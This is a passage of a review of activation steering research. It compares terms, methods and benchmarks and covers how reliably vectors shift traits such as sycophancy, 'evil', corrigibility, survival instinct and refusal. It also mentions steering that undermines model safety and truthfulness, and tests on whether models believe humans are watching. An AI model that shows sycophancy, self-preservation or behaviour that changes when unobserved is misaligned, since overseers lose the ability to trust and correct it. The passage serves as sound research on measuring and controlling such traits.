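Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding a vector made its trait stronger in the model's answers, but their main results concern training. When fine-tuning changed a model's character, the change correlated strongly with how far its activations had moved along the relevant vector. Subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but could harm general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better, because the training data then pushed the weights less toward the trait. The vectors could also be used before training to find examples likely to cause such a shift.

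Other researchers have since used the same procedure to make ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

A short description can still cover several different behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the vectors for evil and sycophancy through a model's initial training and found that they kept changing, mostly early on. As their directions changed, so did the texts they produced. For example, sadism became more common in the "evil" texts early in training. Vectors made from the same description at different stages can therefore produce noticeably different versions of the trait.

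## Why do forum posts and NLP papers describe the same method differently?

When Chen and colleagues published *Persona Vectors* in 2025, researchers already had at least seven terms for adding a vector to a model's activations, or for something similar. Some are synonyms, while others reflect what their inventors wanted to find out. The forum team started by asking about the goals of trained networks. Many researchers in natural language processing (NLP) started from the practical problem of making a model write text with a chosen attribute.

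### Where the names came from

The table gives the earliest use of each term among the works discussed here. A generic phrase like "activation steering" may well have appeared earlier in other works.

| Term | Early use | What it meant there |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | A vector, found by gradient descent, that makes a model write one particular sentence |
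| Algebraic value editing | Maze post, March 2023 | Changing a network's goals by adding or subtracting differences between activations |
| Activation addition | GPT-2-XL post, May 2023 | Adding activations recorded from short prompts, usually in contrasting pairs |
| Activation engineering | GPT-2-XL post, May 2023 | Any change to activations that steers a model |
| Inference-time intervention | Li and colleagues, June 2023 | Shifting the output of selected attention heads towards true answers |
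| Activation steering | Rimsky's posts on sycophancy, summer 2023 | Adding an average difference between activations |
| Representation engineering | Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | Reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling them |
| Representation steering | In use by 2025 | The same as activation steering |

The term "steering vector" has changed its meaning the most. Subramani and colleagues used it for a vector specific to a single sentence. In the GPT-2-XL post, it is a row of vectors, one for each token position in the steering prompt. In the CAA paper, it is one averaged vector that represents a whole behaviour. The three methods share only the last step, in which researchers add the vector or vectors to the activations.

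### Which names are synonyms?

"Activation steering" and "representation steering" are synonyms. The interpretability company Goodfire uses them interchangeably within a few paragraphs of its post *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*.

"Activation engineering" and "representation engineering" overlap but differ in scope. The GPT-2-XL post counts switching off an attention head as activation engineering, though most people would not call that adding a vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 130 papers, says its subject is also called activation engineering or activation steering. It prefers "representation engineering" because researchers can also control a model's representations by changing its weights. LoRRA, the fine-tuning method from Zou and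 colleagues' paper, is therefore representation engineering but not activation steering. The survey is somewhat inconsistent, since its introduction also treats activation steering as one part of the field.

The same survey offers a way to compare methods without relying on their names. It splits each one into two steps:

$$o = \mathrm{RI}(M, S), \qquad y = \mathrm{RC}(F, o, M, x)$$

In the first step, representation identification (RI), researchers run a model $M$ on a set of texts $S$ and calculate an object $o$ that represents a concept. In the second, representation control (RC), they use $o$ and a steering function $F$ to change how $M$ processes a new input $x$ to produce the output $y$.

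For ActAdd, $S$ is one pair of prompts, $o$ is the difference between their activations, and $F$ adds a multiple of $o$ to the residual stream. CAA uses more texts and other token positions, and ITI also works on attention heads instead of the residual stream, but both still add a difference between activations. On this analysis, all three are versions of one procedure. The 2022 method from Subramani and colleagues also adds a vector, but finds it by gradient descent instead of subtraction.

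### Two meanings of "task vector"

"Task vector" is more confusing because it names two operations. In task arithmetic, it is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Readers of the GPT-2-XL post used it in that sense in May 2023. *Learning without training* (2025) describes how the term later spread to activations.

The second meaning comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) explains that researchers typically record the residual stream at the arrows and average it over many prompts for the same task. Adding this average to a run without examples can make the model give opposites. The paper credits Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues with finding this independently.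 Todd's group called its version a "function vector", and Liu and colleagues worked on "in-context vectors" at about the same time, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

Some of these vectors are steering vectors in all but name. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a version, adapted from Liu's group, that subtracts the activation without examples, $\tilde h$, from the activation with them, $h$:

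$$\tau = h - \tilde h$$

This is the ActAdd subtraction, with "examples present" and "examples absent" as the contrast pair. Other versions use an average without subtraction, or select attention heads by their effect on the task. These choices seem to affect the results. Wehner and colleagues cite a comparison by Brumley and colleagues in which in-context vectors were better at changing a model's behaviour, while function vectors were better at making it carry out a function and damaged its output less.

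The weight and activation meanings of "task vector" are also mathematically related. *Learning without training* derives changes to a network's weights that would have the same effect as the examples in a prompt. In networks with a residual stream, these changes include an extra bias, which is equivalent to adding an activation task vector. But creating a task vector in the original, weight-based sense still requires fine-tuning a model first, while creating an activation task vector does not. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) also applies the term to soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of a user's text.

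### Why the team dropped "value editing"

The name of the maze post's conjecture implied that the technique edits values. Thomas Kwa called the name "overly pretentious" and objected that nobody knows what a model's values are. He didn't think that training with human feedback edits values either, and he considered steering even less connected to them. The only link he saw was that steering modifies something that depends on context, which he thought was far too broad a definition of a value.

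Turner agreed but added that only the code repository and the prediction markets still used the name. This suggests that he had already reached the same conclusion and that Kwa's comment did not cause the change.

The idea behind the name remained after the name fell out of use. The GPT-2-XL post still describes activation additions as a way to influence a model's "behaviors and values". Academics also use the word "values". Wehner and colleagues have a category for "values, goals, and ethical principles", and write that researchers have adjusted these with representation engineering, for example by fitting a model to human preferences or changing which ethical theory it applies. Kwa's objection also applies here, because a model that gives utilitarian answers may not hold utilitarian values.

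### The same operation in five texts

The most recent text in this comparison is an NLP benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts.

| Text | What steering is said to change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Maze post, March 2023 | "the net's runtime goals" | Whether the mouse goes to the cheese |
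| GPT-2-XL post, May 2023 | "the kinds of text we want", and later "model goals" | Sample texts, word counts, perplexity |
| CAA paper, August 2024 | Behaviours such as corrigibility, survival instinct and sycophancy | Probability of each answer, GPT-4's ratings |
| ActAdd, October 2024 | "high-level output properties (like topic and sentiment)" | Toxicity, sentiment, fluency, relevance |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | "specific concepts, styles, and safety-related behaviors" | Expression of the concept, and side effects on language, ability and safety |

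The two vocabularies overlap between forum and academia. The GPT-2-XL post uses both, describing the method modestly in its summary and making the claim about goals in its conclusion. The CAA paper combines topics from AI safety with the scored tests that NLP reviewers expect. Its "survival instinct" is a score on multiple-choice questions, which Wehner and colleagues carefully describe as a model's "exhibited" desire for survival.

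Talking about goals was easier to justify for the maze network, because the mouse goes somewhere and an observer can at least ask what it is heading for and whether an edit changed its destination. When GPT-2-XL writes about weddings, the text doesn't show whether the model has acquired a goal or the topic has only become more probable.

### How shard theory led to one set of tests

Shard theory proposes that training gives an agent several goals, each active in particular situations. In the comments on the maze post, Turner inferred from the theory that an agent's active goals should depend on where it received rewards in the past, and that each goal should consist of small circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. The maze team therefore looked for separate goals, and for parts of the network that influenced only one of them.

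Shard theory also suggested an experiment that someone studying text style would have had no reason to run. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the agent's behaviour after accounting for path length. Shard theory predicted that it would, whereas an agent that simply maximises reward should ignore that distance.

One reader liked the work but could not see its connection to shard theory "other than it being Team Shard". Turner answered that the theory had helped him throughout the project, but he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. In the maze post, however, Mini and colleagues write that earlier work on a "truth vector" inspired the idea of subtracting activations to get a cheese vector. Shard theory therefore seems to explain the team's questions better than its method.

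### How controlled generation led to another

NLP researchers had long worked on controlled text generation, in which a model writes text with a required attribute, such as a positive tone. Subramani and colleagues presented their 2022 paper as a contribution to this field. They contrasted their vectors with existing approaches (trainable decoding, prompt design and fine-tuning) and tested them on a standard sentiment task.

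Turner and colleagues adopted the same framing in the 2024 version of ActAdd, and with it the field's tests. They used public datasets for toxicity and sentiment, and reused other researchers' published figures "to establish a common scale". They measured fluency with perplexity because that was the convention. They left out fine-tuning, saying they wanted to consider lighter methods. If they had presented ActAdd as a way to change a model's goals, they would have had trouble omitting fine-tuning, which is the usual way to try.

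With the new tests, researchers could find that other methods worked better, which the maze experiments could not have shown. But a reader had asked whether the maze edit changed the agent's motivation or only its beliefs, and researchers can't settle that with a sentiment classifier. Turner and colleagues do not say that the framing determined their choice of tests. This report infers it from how closely the tests in each text match that text's description of steering.

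Later papers followed a few early ones in choosing what to control. Among the concepts that at least five papers had tried to control, Wehner and colleagues counted 18 experiments on truthfulness, 17 on harmfulness, 16 on toxicity, 11 each on fairness and refusal, 7 on sentiment and 5 on privacy. Goals are not on the list. Wehner and colleagues attribute the popularity of the first three concepts partly to their practical importance and partly to the example of early papers.

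Only two of these 85 experiments failed, one on truthfulness and one on refusal. That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because any significant improvement over the unsteered model counted as a success, and researchers are less likely to publish failures.

### Did different names hide related work?

By 2025, researchers using one name regularly cited work published under another. Wehner and colleagues discuss ActAdd, ITI, CAA, function vectors and in-context vectors together, and cite the maze paper for a possible way to correct a system's goals. A second survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), cites Subramani's paper, ActAdd and function vectors. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) have "activation steering" in their titles and cite both ActAdd and *Representation Engineering*. The different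 names did not stop these researchers from citing each other's work, although their bibliographies can't show how often other papers missed something relevant.

Names may have mattered more in 2023. In the comments on the GPT-2-XL post, one reader pointed to their own 2022 paper on a "Type Vector", built from words in a model's vocabulary to indicate what type of answer it should give. Another reader described "concept algebra", which edits concepts in image generators by similar arithmetic. A search for "steering vector" would find neither term. However, the second reader, who worked in the lab behind concept algebra, said the forum didn't know about it because the lab had not written a blog post.

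Academics could easily miss forum work for a similar reason. Wehner and colleagues credit a November 2023 paper by Wang and Shu as the first to show that adding a steering vector undermines a model's safety, including by making it less truthful. In the summer of 2023, Rimsky had reported on LessWrong that adding her sycophancy vector made a model's answers less truthful. Her result was narrower, since she used a model without chat training, but it is a clear precedent for part of the claim. The place of publication is a more likely reason for the omission than vocabulary, because Rimsky's post and Wang and Shu's paper both have "activation steering" in their titles.

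Renaming a method can also shift credit from one paper to another. Yang and colleagues cite Turner, Zou and Rimsky when they introduce activation steering, but none of their 23 methods is called ActAdd or CAA. The closest is "DiffMean", which adds the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples. They credit it to Marks and Tegmark, who studied how models represent truth. CAA uses the same subtraction, so a reader looking for results on CAA would have to recognise it under the name DiffMean and allow for differences in the prompts and token positions.

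Even a single paper can be hard to search for, because citations to it may differ in title, year or author name. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* lists ActAdd under its original title, *Activation Addition*, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* uses the later one, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Wehner and colleagues date ActAdd to 2024, which makes it look a year newer than ITI, although its first version came out only two months after ITI. They also list the CAA paper under Panickssery, while Yang and colleagues use her earlier name, Rimsky.

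## Do steering vectors work reliably on new prompts and new models?

In the CAA paper, Rimsky and colleagues reported the average effect of each vector on 50 test questions that closely resembled the ones used to make it. A vector could have a large average effect and still fail on some questions, and the test questions were too similar to the original ones to show whether it would work with a different prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested for both problems on a much wider range of behaviours in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (NeurIPS 2024).

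### Forty datasets and a slope

Most of the 40 datasets came from the Anthropic collection that Rimsky had also used, which has 1,000 model-written questions for each trait. They covered risky behaviours such as power-seeking, as well as opinions and tastes such as utilitarianism or an interest in music. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% to choose the layer, and 50% for testing. This avoids a weakness of the CAA paper, in which Rimsky and colleagues chose the layer using their test questions.

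The main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The researchers made vectors as in CAA but added them only at the last token position. They then compared the logits of the two answer tokens, meaning the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. At $m=0$ the two are equally likely, and at $m=2$ $y_+$ gets 88% of their combined probability.

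Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the coefficients $\lambda_k$ are symmetric around zero, the slope is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)$$

A positive slope means the vector works as intended. When the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely, and the researchers call the input anti-steerable.

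### How a good average can hide reversals

By this formula, the steerability of a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its questions. Suppose a dataset has four questions, and the unsteered model is undecided on all of them. The figures here are invented:

| Question | Slope | Wanted answer, coefficient 0 | Wanted answer, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | +1.6 | 50% | 83% |
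| 3 | −0.4 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | −0.8 | 50% | 31% |
| Average | +0.6 | 50% | 61% |

The vector moved half the answers the wrong way, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it works. A vector with a slope of 0.6 on every question would have the same steerability and would raise each answer from 50% to 65%.

Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes in every dataset, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Where the typical slope is close to zero, this could simply mean that the vector has small effects that fall on either side of zero. But in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which looks more like a systematic reversal.

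Corrigibility was among the better cases. Its slopes formed a single cluster around a high median, though they still varied a good deal. Rimsky and colleagues had also found that steering the 7B model had its largest effect on corrigibility.

Other behaviours hardly responded to steering. The researchers checked whether they had picked the wrong layer by repeating the layer search on the worst datasets, but the best layer was nearly always the one they had used. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, or that the model may not represent these behaviours as single directions.

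### Answer letters still matter

Tan and colleagues made A and B the wanted answer equally often, so that the effect of the letters should cancel out, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The letter still helped predict how well steering worked on a given question. The corrigibility vector had more effect when the wanted answer was B, while a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model had more effect when it was A.

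The researchers call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which shifts $m$ by the same amount at every coefficient and doesn't change the slope, so correcting for that preference doesn't remove the bias. If a vector had a slope of 1.3 whenever the wanted answer was B and −0.3 whenever it was A, and each was the wanted answer half the time, its average slope would be 0.5, but steering would still push the model away from the wanted answer on half the questions.

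In some datasets the answer options accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors pick up incidental features, such as the answer options, along with the behaviour. Balancing how often "A" and "B" are the wanted answer cancels the effect of the letters only if the difference between them is the same whichever is wanted, which may not be true.

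An ordinary user's question has no lettered answer choices, so this bias may matter less in conversation, but Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Rimsky's vectors had also changed written answers in the intended direction on average, but neither group measured how many moved the wrong way.

### Changing the prompt

To test steering vectors on new prompts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. For the dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one such sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In some tests, they made the vector under the standard prompt and applied it with the added sentence. In others, they made it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it where the sentence before the user's question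 discouraged it, or the reverse.

Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation between steering under the original and new prompts, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But rank correlation doesn't measure changes in overall strength. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen, and the vectors for several concepts failed to carry over.

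The researchers also compared each transferred vector with one made in the new setting:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $v_A$ comes from the old prompt, $v_B$ comes from the new one, and $D_B$ is the dataset with the new prompt. A value of 1 means nothing was lost in transfer. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because developers would often want to steer a model to do something it does not normally do.

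Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt and 0.59 under the changed ones. A 2B Gemma model and a 70B Llama model showed a similar pattern. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They made new vectors for each model, so they tested whether the method transfers between models, not whether a vector made for one model works in another. Most traits also had only one dataset, so it is hard to tell whether a trait is difficult to steer or its questions are bad.

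### Related methods on up to 36 models

Two main models are not much evidence about language models in general. At ACL 2025, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, reported tests on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They did not test ActAdd or CAA, but three related methods:

- **DoLa** doesn't add a vector. It works out what the model would predict at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen since then, with the aim of making answers more factual.
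- **Function vectors** carry a task over from prompts with examples to a run without them. The researchers build them from selected attention heads.
- **Task vectors**, in the activation sense, have the same purpose, but here they replace the activation at one layer instead of adding to it.

The original DoLa experiments used only the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried the method on ten models and searched for good settings on each. On one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia, but it did not change for five others and fell for three. On another TruthfulQA metric, the gain first reported for Llama was too large because the calculation omitted a step that turns scores into probabilities. Correcting this reduced the gain from 0.23 to 0.11.

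The researchers tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, and translating between English and four other languages. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

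| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer found | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The last two rows overstate how well steering works. For function vectors, the researchers varied the layer, the number of heads and the strength, then kept the best score for each model and task. With only 50 test words per task, some settings will do well by luck. Even with the best settings, nearly a quarter of the model-task combinations failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy.

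Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models the researchers tested that had at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction training tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. The researchers found no pattern in the models' architectures that explained the failures, so a developer would have to test each new model.

These results don't show that CAA varies as much between models, because function and task vectors are meant to reproduce a task from examples, not to strengthen a trait, and DoLa works quite differently. The study is a better argument against testing a method on a few models and describing it as if it worked on all of them, which is common in steering research.

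Da Silva and colleagues end by criticising interpretability research that appears in blog posts "with seemingly exciting results but limited formal evaluation". However, DoLa and task vectors both came from peer-reviewed conference papers, so peer review had not prevented the problem da Silva and colleagues found.

### One setting under changing conditions

A developer who deploys a steered model can't retune the vector for every prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose one layer, vector and coefficient for each method and model and kept them fixed. They report results for CAA and three other methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One of these methods is called ITI, but it adds a trained classifier's direction to the residual stream, unlike the best version of ITI that Li's group found. The results are therefore not a fair test of the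 group's method.

Each setting has to pass three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The wanted answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model. Accuracy rises by at least 5 points, and the effect varies little between inputs. |
| Ability | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by no more than 2 points. |
| Robustness | In the worst of six changed conditions, the average probability is still at least 80% of its original value. |

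Ding and colleagues ran all six conditions only for refusal, with CAA and ITI. These are the average probabilities for CAA in four of the conditions:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA from a tenth of the data | CAA, conflicting rule in prompt | CAA, questions in Chinese | CAA, questions in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
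| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

One of the other two conditions gave the model a role to play, and the other replaced the letters A and B with numbers. Base64 encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

All eight combinations of model and method failed the control gate, although CAA made refusal more likely in every model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA gained 0.12, short of the required 0.15. On Gemma-7B it gained 0.16 but started so low that it still ended below the required 0.70. CAA passed the ability gate on all four models, while ITI failed it on all four.

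The largest drops came with Base64, where every score fell to about 0.5, which is what a model would get by guessing between two answers. Small models may be unable to read Base64 at all. Ding and colleagues report no unsteered scores for any of the changed conditions, so readers can't tell whether the steering failed on Base64 or the model didn't understand the question. Similarly, a conflicting rule might lower the unsteered model's score just as much as the steered model's.

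Another problem with the robustness gate is that it is easier to pass when steering is weak to begin with. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed, falling from 0.58 to 0.48 and so keeping 83% of its starting value. Llama-2-7B-Chat ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77 and kept only 66%.

The column for a tenth of the data reports a test that Rimsky and colleagues had not run. For refusal, CAA worked about as well with a tenth of the pairs as with all of them, which doesn't support Ding and colleagues' claim that data scarcity is one cause of brittleness. For hallucination, CAA weakened from 0.78 to 0.69 in Llama-2-7B-Chat with less data. But the paper gives identical results for hallucination and corrigibility on that model under the original conditions, which suggests a copying error.

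The benchmark also roughly shows how much the effect varied between inputs. For CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average gain was 0.12 and the reported variance was 0.05, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22. The paper defines this variance in two ways, but only the variance of the change fits the zeros it reports for unsteered models. If the changes followed a bell curve, steering would have had the opposite of the intended effect on about three inputs in ten. This is only an estimate, but it is consistent with what Tan and colleagues found.

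### Newer models and other languages

Yang and colleagues tested whether steering set up and tuned in English also worked in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On two Gemma-2 models, the wanted concept often still appeared in the replies, but the side effects tended to get worse, with replies less fluent and less relevant to the user's instruction. A test that measured only whether the concept appeared would have missed the worse side effects.

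A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) gave models questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, then tried to steer them towards acknowledging the cue. This worked reliably in Gemma-3 12B, but not in Gemma-3 4B or Qwen-3.5 9B. Where it did work, it also worked with other kinds of cue and other datasets. Three models are too few to show that the largest one succeeded because of its size.

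*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a preregistered study, found less favourable results for CAA. When it tested vectors on independent data, the shift in the model's preference between answers carried over only in Qwen, and the gain in accuracy did not carry over in any of the selected cases.

### Would better data or a variable strength help?

Better training pairs might make steering more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made with seven prompt variations and reports that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs point in much the same direction as their average, and when the activations for positive and negative examples are clearly separate. Developers could check both before steering and reject a bad dataset. But these correlations don't show that cleaning up the data would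 make a difficult behaviour steerable.

Another possible remedy is to vary the steering strength for each input. A larger fixed coefficient doesn't help with anti-steerable inputs, because it pushes the answer further in the wrong direction. The method would have to detect these inputs and either set the coefficient to zero or reverse its sign.

Some methods already adjust the steering strength. PSR, one of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues tested, learns to set the strength at each token from the model's activations. On the larger Gemma model, a version of PSR that acts on every layer raised the score for expressing a concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but weakened other abilities somewhat. That average gain is large, but it doesn't show whether fewer inputs move in the opposite direction from the one intended. For reasoning models, *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via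 State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes ReBalance, which adjusts its vector as the model reasons to prevent both too much and too little reasoning.

### Which earlier claims do these results limit?

Rimsky and colleagues claim that CAA can "consistently steer" the behaviours they tested. Apart from sycophancy, this fairly describes most of their average results on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't hold for individual questions or extend to behaviours in general. They also expected a vector averaged over a large dataset to represent the behaviour more cleanly. However, the answer-letter bias shows that an incidental feature can still affect steering after averaging over hundreds of balanced pairs.

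In March 2023, the maze team made a broader conjecture that simple vectors could deeply change "a range of alignment-relevant model properties". Some of the properties that Tan and colleagues tested do respond to steering, so the conjecture is not entirely wrong. But their results give no reason to assume that an untested property will respond.

Turner and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that ActAdd's results replicated on two larger models, but Da Silva's results for related methods show that success on two more models is weak evidence that a method will work on others. Turner expected CAA to work as well on the most capable models, though he later called that expectation wrong. The studies here can't test it because the largest models they cover have about 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion.

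## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning on shared benchmarks?

For a long time, claims that steering beats prompting or fine-tuning rested on comparisons each team designed for its own method, as with CAA's baselines. A shared benchmark gives every method the same task, data and scoring. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built one, *AxBench*, which several later papers have reused. They found that prompting worked better, on average, than any steering method they tested.

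### The task and the score

The task in AxBench is to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary request. The concepts come from a public list of features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found in Google's Gemma-2 models. An SAE is a second network that learns to break activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction, which researchers can use as a steering vector, and a short label written by a language model.

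Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. The test then runs as follows:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include it, and the Gemma model supplies 72 ordinary responses to other requests. Methods that need training data learn from these.
2. The model answers ten requests under each method, writing up to 128 tokens per answer.
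3. Steering methods run at 14 different strengths. The researchers pick the best strength for each concept on five of the requests and report the score on the other five.
4. A language model acts as judge and gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the request ($I$) and for fluency ($F$).

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero:

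$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the request asks how to boil an egg. The replies and scores here are invented:

| Reply | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent praise of the bridge, no egg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Clumsy text that half covers both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
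| Good instructions, faint hint of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Good instructions that use the bridge well | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the first two replies above the clumsy one, although one ignores the concept and the other ignores the user's request. The harmonic mean scores both as zero. This matters for steering because a vector that is too weak produces replies that ignore the concept, and one that is too strong produces replies that ignore the request.

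A reply with no zero on any of the three criteria scores at least 1 overall, so if a method averages 0.24, at most 24% of its replies can have met all three even partly.

### The results of January 2025

"Difference in means" is the subtraction CAA uses. LoRA fine-tunes small matrices added to the weights, and LoReFT learns a change to the activations at a few layers. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single steering vector on the example responses.

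| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average of all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 (2B only) |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

The simple vectors did very badly. With difference in means, at least three-quarters of replies failed outright on one of the three scores. The figure for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts because of the method's cost, so it is less certain than the others.

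Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is far behind both prompting and fine-tuning. The comparison with fine-tuning depends on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it changes activations rather than weights, and Yang and colleagues list it as a steering method. If LoReFT counts as steering, then a steering method beat LoRA and full fine-tuning in the 2025 results, though only after gradient training.

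Mismatched data probably explains little of the poor score for difference in means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the original positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in answer to different requests, so the subtraction also picks up differences between the two models' styles. Yang and colleagues removed this problem by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both responses to the same request. Difference in means then improved on the unsteered 9B model by 0.35 on a subset of 50 concepts, close to the original 0.32.

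An objection to the SAE result has been more successful. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, so a feature may fail because its label is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using labelled examples and came close to the LoRA score. However, part of the appeal of SAEs is that they find features without labelled data, which this method requires. LoRA itself also scored well below prompting.

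### Learning from what a prompt does

Later methods closed the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM*, which ICML accepted in 2026, collects the main results for layer 20 and adds its own:

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector trained on preferred and rejected responses | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT trained in the same way | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer, a network that makes a vector from a written description | 0.742 | 1.091 |
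| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A-PSR has the highest score for both models. Its inventors, Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs, started by measuring how a successful prompt changes the activations. They took a response the model had written under a steering prompt, ran the model on it again without that prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. The difference was large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could have continued differently, and almost zero at others. CAA and similar methods, by contrast, add the same vector at every token.

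PSR therefore lets the strength depend on the activation $h$ at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall coefficient, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to steer at this token. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produced. S-PSR does this at one layer and A-PSR at every layer.

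#### Scores at matched coherence

The researchers also tested three traits from the persona vectors work (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), scoring each from 0 to 100. A method can score higher on a trait by steering harder and making the text less coherent, so they searched for the coefficient at which each method's answers were, on average, as coherent as the prompted ones, and compared trait scores there.

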